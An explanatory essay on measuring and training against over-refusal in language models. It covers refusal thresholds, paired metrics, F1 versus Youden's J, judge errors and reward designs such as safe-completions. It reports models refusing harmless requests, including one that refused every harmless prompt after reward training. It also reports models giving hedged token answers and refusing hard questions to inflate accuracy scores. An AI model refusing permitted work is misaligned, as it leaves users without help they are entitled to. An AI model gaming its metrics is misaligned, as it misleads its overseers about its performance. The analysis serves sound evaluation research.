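Developers may simply have decided that false refusals are a price worth paying. Let H be the cost of helping with a harmful request and F the cost of refusing a harmless one. As with penalties for wrong answers, the costs set a threshold. The model should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above

F ÷ (F + H).

Under R1, helping with a harmful request is twice as bad as refusing a harmless one, so refusing is better when the chance of harm is above one third. If helping with a harmful request is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and R1 is lenient by that standard. The ratio could be that high because someone who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, while a harm such as poisoning can't be undone. The model also can't check whether someone asking about shoplifting owns a shop. With a 1% threshold,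 even a perfectly trained model would therefore refuse many harmless requests, and this wouldn't be reward hacking.

In the SSP-Bench results, Claude 3.5 Haiku handled 6.1 more harmful prompts per 100 safely than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but it also refused 29 more harmless prompts per 100. If one borderline request in 100 is harmful, Claude 3.5 Haiku is the better choice only when H is more than about 470 times F. A ratio that high seems plausible for help with a biological weapon, but not for an offensive joke. If one request in ten is harmful, the ratio only has to exceed about 43.

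Hasan and Biswas think that differences between model families reflect deliberate choices. Llama models kept refusing relatively often across generations, while Qwen models up to version 2.5 kept refusing rarely. But companies also reuse data and methods, which would produce the same stability even if nobody chose it. Qwen's low refusal rate also doesn't seem to have lasted. On an older over-refusal leaderboard that Deniz and colleagues used for comparison, a small Qwen 2.5 model scored 89%, while the Qwen 3.5 models scored 78–80%.

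If developers deliberately accept false refusals as a trade-off, they should get some safety in return, but many false refusals don't seem to provide any. Llama-3-8B refused about 14 times as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as Qwen2.5-7B and was no better at resisting the harmful ones. Across the SSP-Bench models, false refusals were most common for prompts about hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history or politics (13.3%), and much rarer for illegal activities (3.3%). The opposite pattern would make more sense if developers were mainly trying to prevent serious physical harm, but a company worried about its reputation might prefer this one.

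The fine-tuning results are mixed. GOAL nearly tripled the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that Llama-2-7B answered, with no change on JailbreakBench. On a second collection of harmful prompts, however, its safety score fell from 99.8% to 98.6%, so unsafe responses rose roughly sevenfold, from about 0.2% to 1.4%. A developer with a high enough H could reasonably reject the change.

Developers' writing about over-refusal suggests that they didn't intend much of it. Bai and colleagues concede in a footnote to *Constitutional AI* that evasiveness is sometimes a virtue, but they treat it as a problem and trace it to their own raters. Preventing harm can justify refusing a request when the risk is small but real, but it can't justify refusing to stop a Python process, because there is no harm to prevent.

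## How are metrics paired so that refusal shows up?

Developers can usually expose refusal with a paired metric. This means reporting a measure that refusing improves, such as the leak rate, next to one that refusing makes worse, such as the student's gain. Many pairs still miss refusal, because the second measure tests the wrong thing or because an average hides the failure. A careful check has six steps:

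1. Name what a refusing model would sacrifice.
2. Measure that on the same items as the first metric, or on closely matched ones.
3. Score trivial baselines on both measures. These are policies that ignore their input, such as always refusing.
4. Report coverage (how often the model attempts the task).
5. Plot both measures over the course of training.
6. Read a sample of the outputs that score best on the first metric.

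### Measuring what refusal would cost

The second metric has to measure the specific loss caused by refusing or saying too little, because a general test of ability can miss it completely. When a tutor refuses to help, the student learns less. A summariser that says too little omits key facts, and a model that refuses anything alarming fails to answer harmless requests that look harmful.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, trained six models to be safer. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, raised its average safety score from 54% to 90%. Its average on tests of knowledge, maths and coding also rose, from 70.7% to 75.3%, so a developer who paired safety only with general ability would have seen no decline. But on XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, the share it answered fell from 86.4% to 74.4%, which means its refusals nearly doubled. Maths and coding problems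 rarely look dangerous, so a model can do well on them even if it refuses everything that does.

Matching the items makes the comparison much easier to interpret. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set share a task but name different target proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one with the highest risk rating. If a model answers the first prompt and refuses the third, the type of task can't be the reason.

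*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used a looser pairing of 61 routine biology tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often, partly because the researchers chose routine tasks full of alarming terms and hazardous ones that avoided them. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, so the combinations that caught the most hazards were mostly the ones that refused the most overall. A test with only the hazardous tasks would have ranked those combinations as the safest.

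Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that if a safety test has no harmless requests (a benign arm), a model that refuses nearly everything can score about as well as one that still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Scoring a model that does nothing

One way to test a metric is to score a trivial agent with it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did this with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. The correct result for these tasks is an unchanged database, which is also the result of doing nothing. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

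Reporting the possible and impossible tasks separately would have made this obvious, because the empty agent passes all of the impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. The problem is smaller in τ-bench's retail section, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an agent that does nothing passes 5 of 115 tasks. Some newer benchmarks report how a trivial agent scores. In *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent that gives one fixed, uninformative reply and uses no tools passes 0 of 397 tasks.

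The metrics also need a baseline that does too much. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass a few τ-bench tasks (2% in the airline section and 3.6% in retail) by printing the entire database, because the grader only checked whether the right text appeared somewhere. For a tutor, reasonable baselines would be a polite refusal, an empty message, one fixed hint for every problem, and the full solution. The first three should do badly on the measure of learning, and the last should do badly on leaks. If any of them does well on both, the metrics are flawed, and the developer should fix them before comparing real tutors.

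### Coverage, training curves and samples

Coverage reveals partial refusal, which two averages can easily miss. Recording the source of each refusal also helps. In the tests by Wintermute and colleagues, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model refused only 4% after it had started reasoning. Training the model differently might not reduce the refusals caused by the filter.

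Developers also have to check coverage for each model, because a pattern across many models can't rule out excessive refusal in any one of them. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models both harmful and benign instructions. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the benign ones, and this rate had almost no correlation (−0.099) with how often they carried out harmful instructions. The paper concludes that models with few violations don't achieve this by refusing indiscriminately. That seems right for most of them, since 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10% of benign instructions. But Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, which is a problem despite the lack of correlation across models.

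Plotting both measures during training shows when training went wrong. If the leak rate falls while the gain holds steady, the tutor is probably learning to scaffold. If both fall and the dialogues get shorter, it may be learning to refuse. The measurements have to be frequent, since the question-answering model described earlier almost stopped answering within ten training steps. Sun and colleagues plotted something similar without retraining, by raising their models' adjustable safety setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. General ability barely changed, while safety rose and the models became more conservative on XSTest. A developer can use a curve like this, but not a single final score, to pick the point where further safety would make the model too conservative.

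The last step is to read some outputs, especially those with the best score on the first metric and the worst on the second. This doesn't take long, because if 10% of the outputs in a group are refusals, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. *MultiVerse* used a sample to find out why agents often finished a task without information that only the user had. Of 4,736 such attempts, 100 were read twice, and the agent hadn't clearly asked for the information in any of them. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking at suspiciously good results too. In a cybersecurity benchmark, agents kept passing one kind of task because of a bug in the test environment.

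### Combining the two scores

It is awkward to choose between models using two numbers, so developers often combine them into one. How they combine them matters a great deal. The table below combines the gain and the share of dialogues without a leak for the three-tutor example.

| Tutor | Gain | No leak | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Both in the same dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling | 36 | 90% leak, so 10 | 23 | 15.7 | 0–10% |
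| Scaffolding | 25 | 90 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 15–25% |
| Refusing | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

All three methods rank the scaffolding tutor first. But the arithmetic mean gives the refusing tutor 50, not far behind, because a perfect score on one measure offsets a zero on the other. A tutor beats the refuser on this mean only if its gain is larger than its leak rate. The reward with λ = 1 has the same condition, so a developer who selects tutors by the arithmetic mean recreates that reward's incentives. The untrained model that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues started from would score lower on this mean than a tutor that refused everything.

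The harmonic mean is zero whenever either score is zero, so it rules out total refusal, but partial refusal can still raise it. If the telling tutor starts refusing one student in three at random, its gain falls to 24 points and the share of dialogues without a leak rises to 40%, so its harmonic mean nearly doubles, from 15.7 to 30.

Averages can hide an even worse failure. A tutor could refuse to help half its students and tell the other half the answer. If every student who hears the answer solves the problem and no other student does, 50% of dialogues end with a solution and 50% contain no leak. The harmonic mean of these rates is also 50%, higher than the scaffolding tutor's, even though no dialogue has both a solution and no leak.

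Counting the dialogues that succeed on both metrics avoids this. An exact count requires results for each dialogue, but the two overall rates limit how high or low it can be. The last column of the table treats the gain as the share of dialogues that turned a failure into a success, which assumes that no student does worse afterwards. On that assumption, the telling tutor succeeded on both metrics in at most 10% of dialogues and the scaffolding tutor in at least 15%, so the scaffolding tutor ranks higher whatever the individual results are.

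*SocraticRepair* (2026) compared a tutor for debugging code with GPT-4o, using 159 dialogues for each. SocraticRepair's tutor completed 93.1% of its dialogues successfully and gave away the answer too early in 12.6%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95.6% and 33.3%. By the same calculation, between 81% and 87% of SocraticRepair's dialogues must have been successful without an early disclosure, compared with 62–67% of GPT-4o's. SocraticRepair's tutor clearly did better, although the success rate may not measure teaching very well. All the unsuccessful dialogues had technical failures in the tutor's or simulated student's output, and none is listed as a case where the student stayed stuck.

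Even the joint count needs a baseline, because some students would have solved the problem without help. A tutor that refuses gets credit for all of them unless the developer measures improvement or subtracts the joint count for a silent tutor.

### Why F1 can favour refusing everything

For safety training, many researchers combine the two kinds of error with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that were for harmful prompts. If the model refuses h harmful prompts and b harmless ones, and answers m harmful ones,

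F1 = 2h ÷ (2h + b + m).

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, used this score with 313 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. A model that refused all of them would score 626 ÷ 1,126, or 55.6%. That is higher than 4 of the 24 results in their comparison. These are the results for one of their models, Qwen3-8B, with the difference between the two refusal rates added:

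| Version | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | F1 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.6% | 11.8% | 76.5% | 61.8 |
| SafeChain | 40.7% | 11.0% | 51.4% | 29.7 |
| R2D | 98.5% | 71.8% | 62.9% | 26.7 |
| PreSafe | 95.5% | 10.8% | 89.8% | 84.7 |
| Always refusing (calculated) | 100% | 100% | 55.6% | 0 |

SafeChain, R2D and PreSafe are training methods. PreSafe, the paper's own method, scores highest on both measures. R2D has a much higher F1 than SafeChain, even though R2D's model refused nearly three quarters of ordinary, harmless requests. A model that always refuses would also have a higher F1 than SafeChain.

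The F1 score for always refusing also depends on the number of harmless prompts. With 100 of them instead of 500, it would be 86%, and with 5,000 it would be 11%. An F1 score for refusals therefore means little unless the paper also gives the score for always refusing on the same prompts. Reporting the rates of false and missed refusals separately is much safer. *RefusalBench* (2025), which is unrelated to the protein design benchmark of the same name, does this alongside its F1 score.

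The last column of the table is the true-refusal rate minus the false-refusal rate. Statisticians call this Youden's J and usually write it as a number from −1 to 1. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing judges, for reasons that also apply to refusals. J doesn't change with the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlike F1, it gives credit for correctly answering harmless ones. A model that always refuses or never refuses scores 0, and one that refuses at random scores 0 on average, whatever its refusal rate.

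Ranking models by J instead of refusal rate can change the order a lot. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts, more than any other model, but its J was only 0.038. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, and ranked seventh by refusal rate. *SLIM* (2026), which compares ways of merging several trained models into one, shows a similar effect. One method's models refused 66.6% of harmful prompts and another's refused 52.6%, but the first also refused 19.3% of harmless prompts, against 5.1% for the second. Averaging the harmful refusal rate with the harmless non-refusal rate ranks models in the same order as J. This average is 73.6 for the first method and 73.7 for the second, which removes the first method's 14-point lead on harmful prompts.

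J still depends on which refusals the researchers count as correct. The riskiest prompts in the protein-design benchmark describe legitimate research, so a high J there shows that a model reacts to risk, but not necessarily that it should have refused. J also weights both error rates equally, which is wrong if one kind of error does far more harm than the other.

### The mixture test

On a plot of true refusals against false refusals, models that refuse at random fall on a straight diagonal line, and J is a model's height above that line. A plot of tutors' gain against their leak rate has a similar line. If a tutor randomly mixes refusing with telling, its gain and leak rate both rise in proportion to how often it tells, so it falls on a straight line between a tutor that always refuses and one that always tells. A tutor that teaches should lie well above this line, with more gain than its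 leaks can explain.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses the same geometry for question answering. Refusing at random lowers the share of questions answered correctly along a straight line, which reaches zero when the model refuses everything. A model that mostly refuses questions it would have got wrong stays above the line.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues didn't run this test on their tutors, but their published figures are enough to illustrate it. Their telling tutor (λ = 0) had a gain of 36.2 points and a leak rate of 89.5%, and the calculation assumes that a refusing tutor would have zero for both. The line is then

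gain = 36.2 ÷ 89.5 × leak rate ≈ 0.40 × leak rate.

| Tutor | Leak rate | Gain on the line | Actual gain | Height above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 4.3 | 25.3 | 21.0 |
| λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 2.2 | 21.2 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 14.2 | 33.1 | 18.9 |
| Hard, λ = 1 | 5.3% | 2.1 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| Solve reward removed | 3.4% | 1.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 0.9% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
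| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 2.6% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| SocraticLM | 40.4% | 16.3 | 15.9 | −0.4 |
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.9 | 11.3 | −0.6 |

The tutor with λ = 0.75 passes easily. Its gain is about six times that of a tutor that has the same leak rate but simply tells some students the answer and refuses the rest. LearnLM 1.5 Pro's results almost exactly match those expected from a tutor that tells 3% of students the answer and refuses the rest.

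Being on the line doesn't mean LearnLM refused anyone. The untrained model and SocraticLM, an earlier tutoring model, are also on it, and they leak answers far too often to be mostly refusing. Ineffective teaching can put a tutor there too. Failing the test is a reason to read the dialogues. Passing by a wide margin is fairly good evidence that the tutor does more than give away answers and refuse to help.

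The strength of this evidence depends on two assumptions. The first is that all the tutors face the same problems, student and leak judge, which they did here. The second is that the refusing tutor's student gains nothing, which may be wrong because students can improve a little by trying again. If trying again were worth even one point, the line would be at 2.0 points for LearnLM 1.5 Pro's leak rate, above the tutor's actual 1.5 points. Such small gaps are probably noise anyway, since 2.6% of 500 dialogues is only 13.

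Another assumption is that the tutor chooses at random whom to tell. A tutor could instead leak answers only on problems the student almost never solves alone, where each leak adds the most. A leak can add at most one full success, so a stricter line sets the gain equal to the leak rate. If refused students gain nothing, any tutor above that line must have helped some students without leaking. The λ = 0.75 tutor is also above this line, with a gain of 25.3 points against a leak rate of 10.6%. GPT-4o is below it, with 33.1 points against 35.2%, although it may well have taught something.

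The test is weakest against a tutor that mixes refusing with good teaching. A tutor that refused half its students and taught the others exactly as the λ = 0.75 tutor does would have a leak rate of 5.3% and a gain of 12.7 points, almost identical to the hard tutor in the table. If it refused 70% of students, the figures would be 3.2% and 7.6 points, very close to the tutor trained without a solve reward. Both hypothetical tutors would be well above the line. There is no sign that either of the real tutors refused so often, but the two averages can't rule it out, so coverage, which can, should be reported with them.

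### Refusals that nobody counts

All of these calculations depend on recognising a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a harm classifier is the wrong tool for this because it checks whether a response contains harmful content. A needless refusal contains none, so the classifier correctly labels it "safe". When the researchers tried a harm classifier on fine-tuned models, it usually reported less over-refusal than a simple search for typical refusal phrases.

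Phrase lists also miss many refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines the refusals missed by a method that detects them by their opening words. About 37% began by deflecting the request and 26% by pushing back against it. Another 25% were plain refusals in words that weren't on the list, such as "No, I cannot". About 4% sounded helpful at first and declined later. A model trained against such a list could lower its measured refusal rate just by changing its wording.

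Partial answers are harder, because people can reasonably disagree about whether they are refusals. Weidener and colleagues had three language models sort each response into five categories:

| Category | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 52.8% |
| Partial answer with caveats | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal, such as answering a narrower question | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
| Off-topic, cut off or without content | 1.3% |

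The overall refusal rate is 30.2% counting direct and indirect refusals, 31.5% with unusable responses added, and 47.3% with partial answers added. The paper's methods section defines the main rate as direct refusals plus unusable responses, but its results section uses direct plus indirect refusals. These two definitions differ by only 0.2 points, while including partial answers changes the rate much more.

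Empty, garbled and cut-off replies cause the most trouble because each metric handles them differently. Any metric that counts bad events scores an empty message as a success, and some graders even give it credit for the task. Zhu and colleagues found that a judge in WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, accepted empty replies as correct whenever the expected answer was "N/A". The two biology benchmarks count such replies in opposite ways. In a control test of prompts that every model should refuse, Weidener and colleagues counted empty replies as refusals, while Wintermute and colleagues counted runs without usable output as not blocked. About 10% of the runs by Wintermute and colleagues had no usable output, so this choice could shift some refusal rates by several points. Giving such replies their own category is safer, as with the malfunctioning tutor whose messages were mostly empty.

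The judge's mistakes also distort comparisons between models. If a judge catches a share t of real leaks and wrongly flags a share f of clean dialogues, a tutor with a true leak rate x gets a measured rate of

t × x + f × (1 − x).

Collot and colleagues point out that the measured difference between two models is then the true difference multiplied by the judge's J, which is the share of violations it catches minus the share of clean responses it wrongly flags. One judge in their examples caught 76% of violations and wrongly flagged 15% of clean responses, so it would shrink a true difference of 10 points to about 6.

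This assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes with every model, but as described earlier, it raises false alarms on hints and hardly ever on refusals. With the same error rates, the scaffolding tutor's leak rate of 10% would be measured as 21%, while the refusing tutor's would stay near 0%. The judge's errors would exaggerate the refusing tutor's advantage instead of shrinking it. Developers can check for this by measuring the judge's errors separately on hints, full solutions and refusals.

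### Can the second metric be gamed too?

The second metric is also a proxy, so a model can learn to satisfy it without helping. The obvious way for a tutor to do this is to give vague hints. The small hint-writing model described earlier learned to ask "What do we know about the problem?", which a judge might accept as teaching. *PEARL* (2026) scores tutors on completeness as well as leaks, and marks down dialogues that stop too early or skip key steps. That should catch a tutor that gives up, though a judge might still give a long series of empty questions a high score. A more direct check would be to give each student a hint written for a different problem. If students do just as well with these hints, the original ones weren't helping.

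A model can also offer token compliance, doing just enough for a judge to count an attempt. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 leading models often gave hedged, partial answers to the riskiest prompts, which a yes-or-no refusal rate doesn't detect. Nothing suggests that these models learned to do this for a score, but a model under pressure to refuse less could learn the same habit. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research agents, warns that a judge with no fixed criteria tends to give empty or hedging answers some credit for fluent writing. It uses a fixed checklist of things an answer must mention and support with evidence, and takes away credit if the agent falsely claims that its tools found nothing. A model can still game a checklist by mentioning every item without explaining any, so it's worth having someone read a few top-scoring answers.

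Refusing only the hard questions is probably the easiest trick to miss. Suppose a model gets 90% of 50 easy questions right and 30% of 50 hard ones, for 60% overall. If it refuses all the hard ones, its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises to 90%, but it answers only 45% of all questions correctly. To catch this, a developer can score refusals as failures, report coverage separately for easy and hard questions, or compare two models only on questions that both attempted.

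*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) shows how much results can depend on whether refusals are scored. In one of its tests, models had to write paragraphs supporting false claims, and some often declined. When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that did support the claims, the models that declined most looked the most persuasive. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 91%, compared with a median of 63%. It may have skipped the claims that were hardest to defend, or it may be more persuasive. The second explanation is at least plausible, because leaving out the refusals also made this test agree better with other tests of persuasion (the average correlation rose from −0.26 to 0.38). Scoring only the attempts can be the right way to measure what a model is able to do, but it's the wrong way to measure how much help people get from it.

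### Is the reward to blame?

A bad pair of scores shows that a model avoids the bad event by giving less help, but not whether a reward taught it to. For example, the R1-Distill-Qwen-7B model answered fewer XSTest questions after safety training, even though Sun and colleagues trained it to imitate written responses and used no reward for refusing. When they fine-tuned the same model in the ordinary way on the same data, it answered even fewer, only 68%.

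Comparing released versions of a model also doesn't show whether training caused a change in refusals. Weidener and colleagues found that J fell by 65% between earlier versions of Claude Opus and Opus 4.7, with no improvement in detecting the riskiest prompts. But 99.8% of the direct and indirect refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same safety-policy code, and the researchers think these refusals come from the service around the models, not the models' weights. If so, a stricter filter could have caused the drop in J without any change in training.

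Comparing checkpoints from a single training run is more informative. If the starting model refuses 1% of a fixed set of problems and a later checkpoint refuses 20%, with the same prompt and no filter, the training caused the change. To find out whether the reward caused it, a developer has to change only the reward and train again from the same starting model, on the same data and for the same number of steps. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they removed the solve reward. Results vary between runs, so a difference of a few points doesn't mean much without several runs for each reward.

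The training records can add more direct evidence. GRPO gives every sampled dialogue an advantage, so a developer can check whether refusals usually scored above their group's average. If they did, and refusals became more common afterwards, the reward is very likely responsible. If refusals usually scored below average and still became more common, the cause is probably something else, such as updates from other problems that happen to make refusing more likely.

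## Which rewards stop refusal from paying?

When the reward itself makes refusing pay, developers can change how it combines help with safety instead of only adjusting the weights. For a tutor, there are three simple ways to combine the student's gain with a leak check:

- A penalty subtracts λ for a leak but still pays for the gain.
- A gate replaces the whole reward with −λ after a leak, however much the student gained.
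- A product multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, neither of which can be negative.

### Penalty, gate and product

Let the helpfulness score be the gain, and let the safety score be 0 for a dialogue with a leak and 1 for any other. If gains and leaks are independent, the average rewards are

penalty: gain − λ × leak rate,

gate: gain × (1 − leak rate) − λ × leak rate,

product: gain × (1 − leak rate).

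| Tutor | Penalty, λ = 1 | Gate, λ = 1 | Penalty, λ = 3 | Gate, λ = 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling | −0.540 | −0.864 | −2.340 | −2.664 | 0.036 |
| Scaffolding | 0.150 | 0.125 | −0.050 | −0.075 | 0.225 |
| Refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the gate, the scaffolding tutor earns 0.225 − 0.1λ, so refusing earns more once λ exceeds 2.25. This threshold is slightly lower than the plain penalty's 2.5 because the tutor now also loses its gain when it leaks. The gate's advantage is that telling never earns more than scaffolding, even at λ = 0, whereas under the plain penalty it does when λ is very small.

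Leaks and gains aren't independent in practice, because leaks raise gains. If every leak turned a failure into a success, leaks would account for 10 of the scaffolding tutor's 25 points. The tutor's average reward under the gate would then be 0.15 − 0.1λ, and refusing would earn a higher reward when λ is above 1.5. EDUARDO's gates give a rejected dialogue −0.2, a penalty far below either threshold.

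Under the product, refusing never earns more than scaffolding. With a yes-or-no leak check, the product is a gate with λ = 0, so a leak can take away the tutor's reward but can't push it below what a refusal earns. The product also tolerates false alarms from the judge well. If the judge flags 30% of the scaffolding tutor's dialogues instead of 10%, scaffolding still earns 0.175 under the product, while the gate's threshold falls to about 0.58.

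The product also changes what GRPO reinforces. If no reward is negative, a refusal that earns 0 can never score above its group's average. In the earlier example of a very hard problem, a refusal got an advantage of +0.77 because three of the other dialogues were penalised. Under the product, all eight dialogues would earn 0 and the group would produce no update.

This assumes that a refusal gets no credit for helpfulness. If a judge scores helpfulness and gives a polite refusal more than 0.225, refusing is once again rewarded more than scaffolding. Judges do sometimes credit refusals. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model made four attempts at a harmless request. The refusal received a reward of 2.0, below the best answer's 2.5 but above the other two answers. Measuring the student's gain directly avoids this problem, but most chatbots have no test that would measure it.

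### What the product gives up

A reward that never goes below zero gives a model little reason to refuse when it can rarely help safely. Suppose a tutor leaks in 95% of dialogues about a certain kind of problem, and its students gain 20 points in the rest. The product reward is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which is more than the 0 for refusing, so the tutor maximizes its reward by continuing to try, even though it usually leaks. Under a gate with λ = 1, its reward for trying would be −0.94, so it would do better to refuse.

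Giving refusals no credit is a bigger problem when a bad answer is dangerous. If unsafe answers also earn 0, a model that breaks a safety policy in 99 of 100 attempts at a request still earns more by attempting it than by refusing. Giving refusals some credit helps, but it takes a lot to make the model cautious. If a full and safe answer earns 1 and a refusal earns *u*, the model should attempt an answer whenever its chance of staying safe is above *u*. For it to refuse at a 1% risk of harm, *u* must exceed 0.99. If the judge gave that much credit on harmless requests too, refusing them would earn almost as much as answering.

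*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) deliberately rewards refusals more than wrong answers, to train models to give up on problems they can't solve. A wrong answer scores −1 and a refusal scores 0, much like the three-valued rewards for abstention. Models trained to be helpful rarely refuse, so for each failed attempt, the method also adds a copy that ends in a refusal. This gives training an example where refusing scores higher.

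### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two reward models that each score a response from 0 to 1. The reward for response i is

rᵢ = hᵢ × sᵢ,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. A response that fully follows the safety policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between.

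The helpfulness score can be high for either of two reasons. The response may do what the user asked, or it may help indirectly by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. A bare "I can't help with that" therefore earns little even though it is perfectly safe. These invented scores for a risky request show the intended effect:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
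| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The general overview earns the highest reward, which partly answers the objection that a product reward encourages the model to gamble. A model that can give a safe partial answer doesn't have to choose between a risky full answer and refusing. The objection still applies when even a partial answer would be unsafe, and the model's caution then depends on how much reward a refusal gets.

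Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and keeping the rest of the training the same. They compared the two versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A grader scored the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4, with 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice, 3 for a partial answer or concrete alternatives, and 4 for a full answer. A model that gave only bare refusals would average 1, so measuring helpfulness alongside safety would reveal that it was refusing everything.

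The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, and about as safe on the others. Its helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Much of that last increase probably comes from replacing bare refusals with refusals that offer alternatives, which score higher with both the reward and the grader.

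Human reviewers are a better check because they didn't see OpenAI's safety policy. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Responses rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The first two rows are the controlled comparison. The difference between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

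This is good evidence that safe-completion training works better than refusal training, but not that the product is the reason. The researchers also changed an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated examples of direct answers, safe partial answers and refusals with alternatives. The safe-completion model also did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, where the model has the least reason to decline under a product. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

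### Rule-based rewards and a model that refused everything

OpenAI's earlier method added rewards instead of multiplying them. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. A language model then checked each response against simple statements, such as "contains an apology" or "refuses", and the total reward was

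helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is mostly the probability that one of the statements is true. The researchers chose the weights w so that good responses would score above worse ones. For a harmless request, the rules penalise refusing directly.

The comparison model, trained on human safety ratings, may be the clearest published case of a reward training a language model to refuse. After its first training run, it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set and had a "perfect" safety score. Mu and colleagues traced the refusals to the ratings. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety ratings had this effect even though they were only 1% of the reward model's data.

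The researchers added a poorly rated refusal to every harmless prompt and trained again. The second model no longer refused everything, and it is the one in this table of human evaluations:

| Training | No unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings, corrected | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards avoided most of the over-refusal but allowed more unsafe responses. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, about 4% of the responses were unsafe, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings. The method also depends on identifying harmless prompts correctly. People agreed with only 85% of the automatic labels that marked a prompt as one to answer, so the reward sometimes penalised refusals that people would have wanted.

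### Competing rewards

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also reward harmless and harmful prompts differently, but they focus mainly on the model's reasoning. They argue that many models decide to refuse almost immediately and then write reasoning that merely justifies the refusal. Exploring what a harmful answer would involve might help a model tell a dangerous request from one that only looks dangerous.

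For a harmful prompt, their method gives separate rewards to the reasoning and the answer:

reasoning reward = harmfulness of the reasoning, up to a maximum of 0.3,

answer reward = 1 − harmfulness of the answer.

In one half of the training, a bare refusal gets the full score for the answer, so nothing there discourages refusing. The other half uses harmless prompts and rewards the model for answering helpfully instead of refusing. Kim and Kumar included it specifically to stop the model from collapsing into refusals.

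SEAR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained and compared with two baselines. One received only the answer reward on harmful prompts. The other received both rewards, but their sum was applied to the whole response, so training didn't link each reward to the part of the response that produced it. As a result, the second baseline's reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

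The combined score below is the quadratic mean of how often the model resisted attacks meant to elicit harmful answers and how often it answered harmless prompts that look risky. For the last two columns, the researchers began the model's reasoning with harmful sentences written by another model, then measured how safe the final answer was on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Training | Combined score | ClearHarm safety | Fortress safety |
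|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both rewards on the whole response | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
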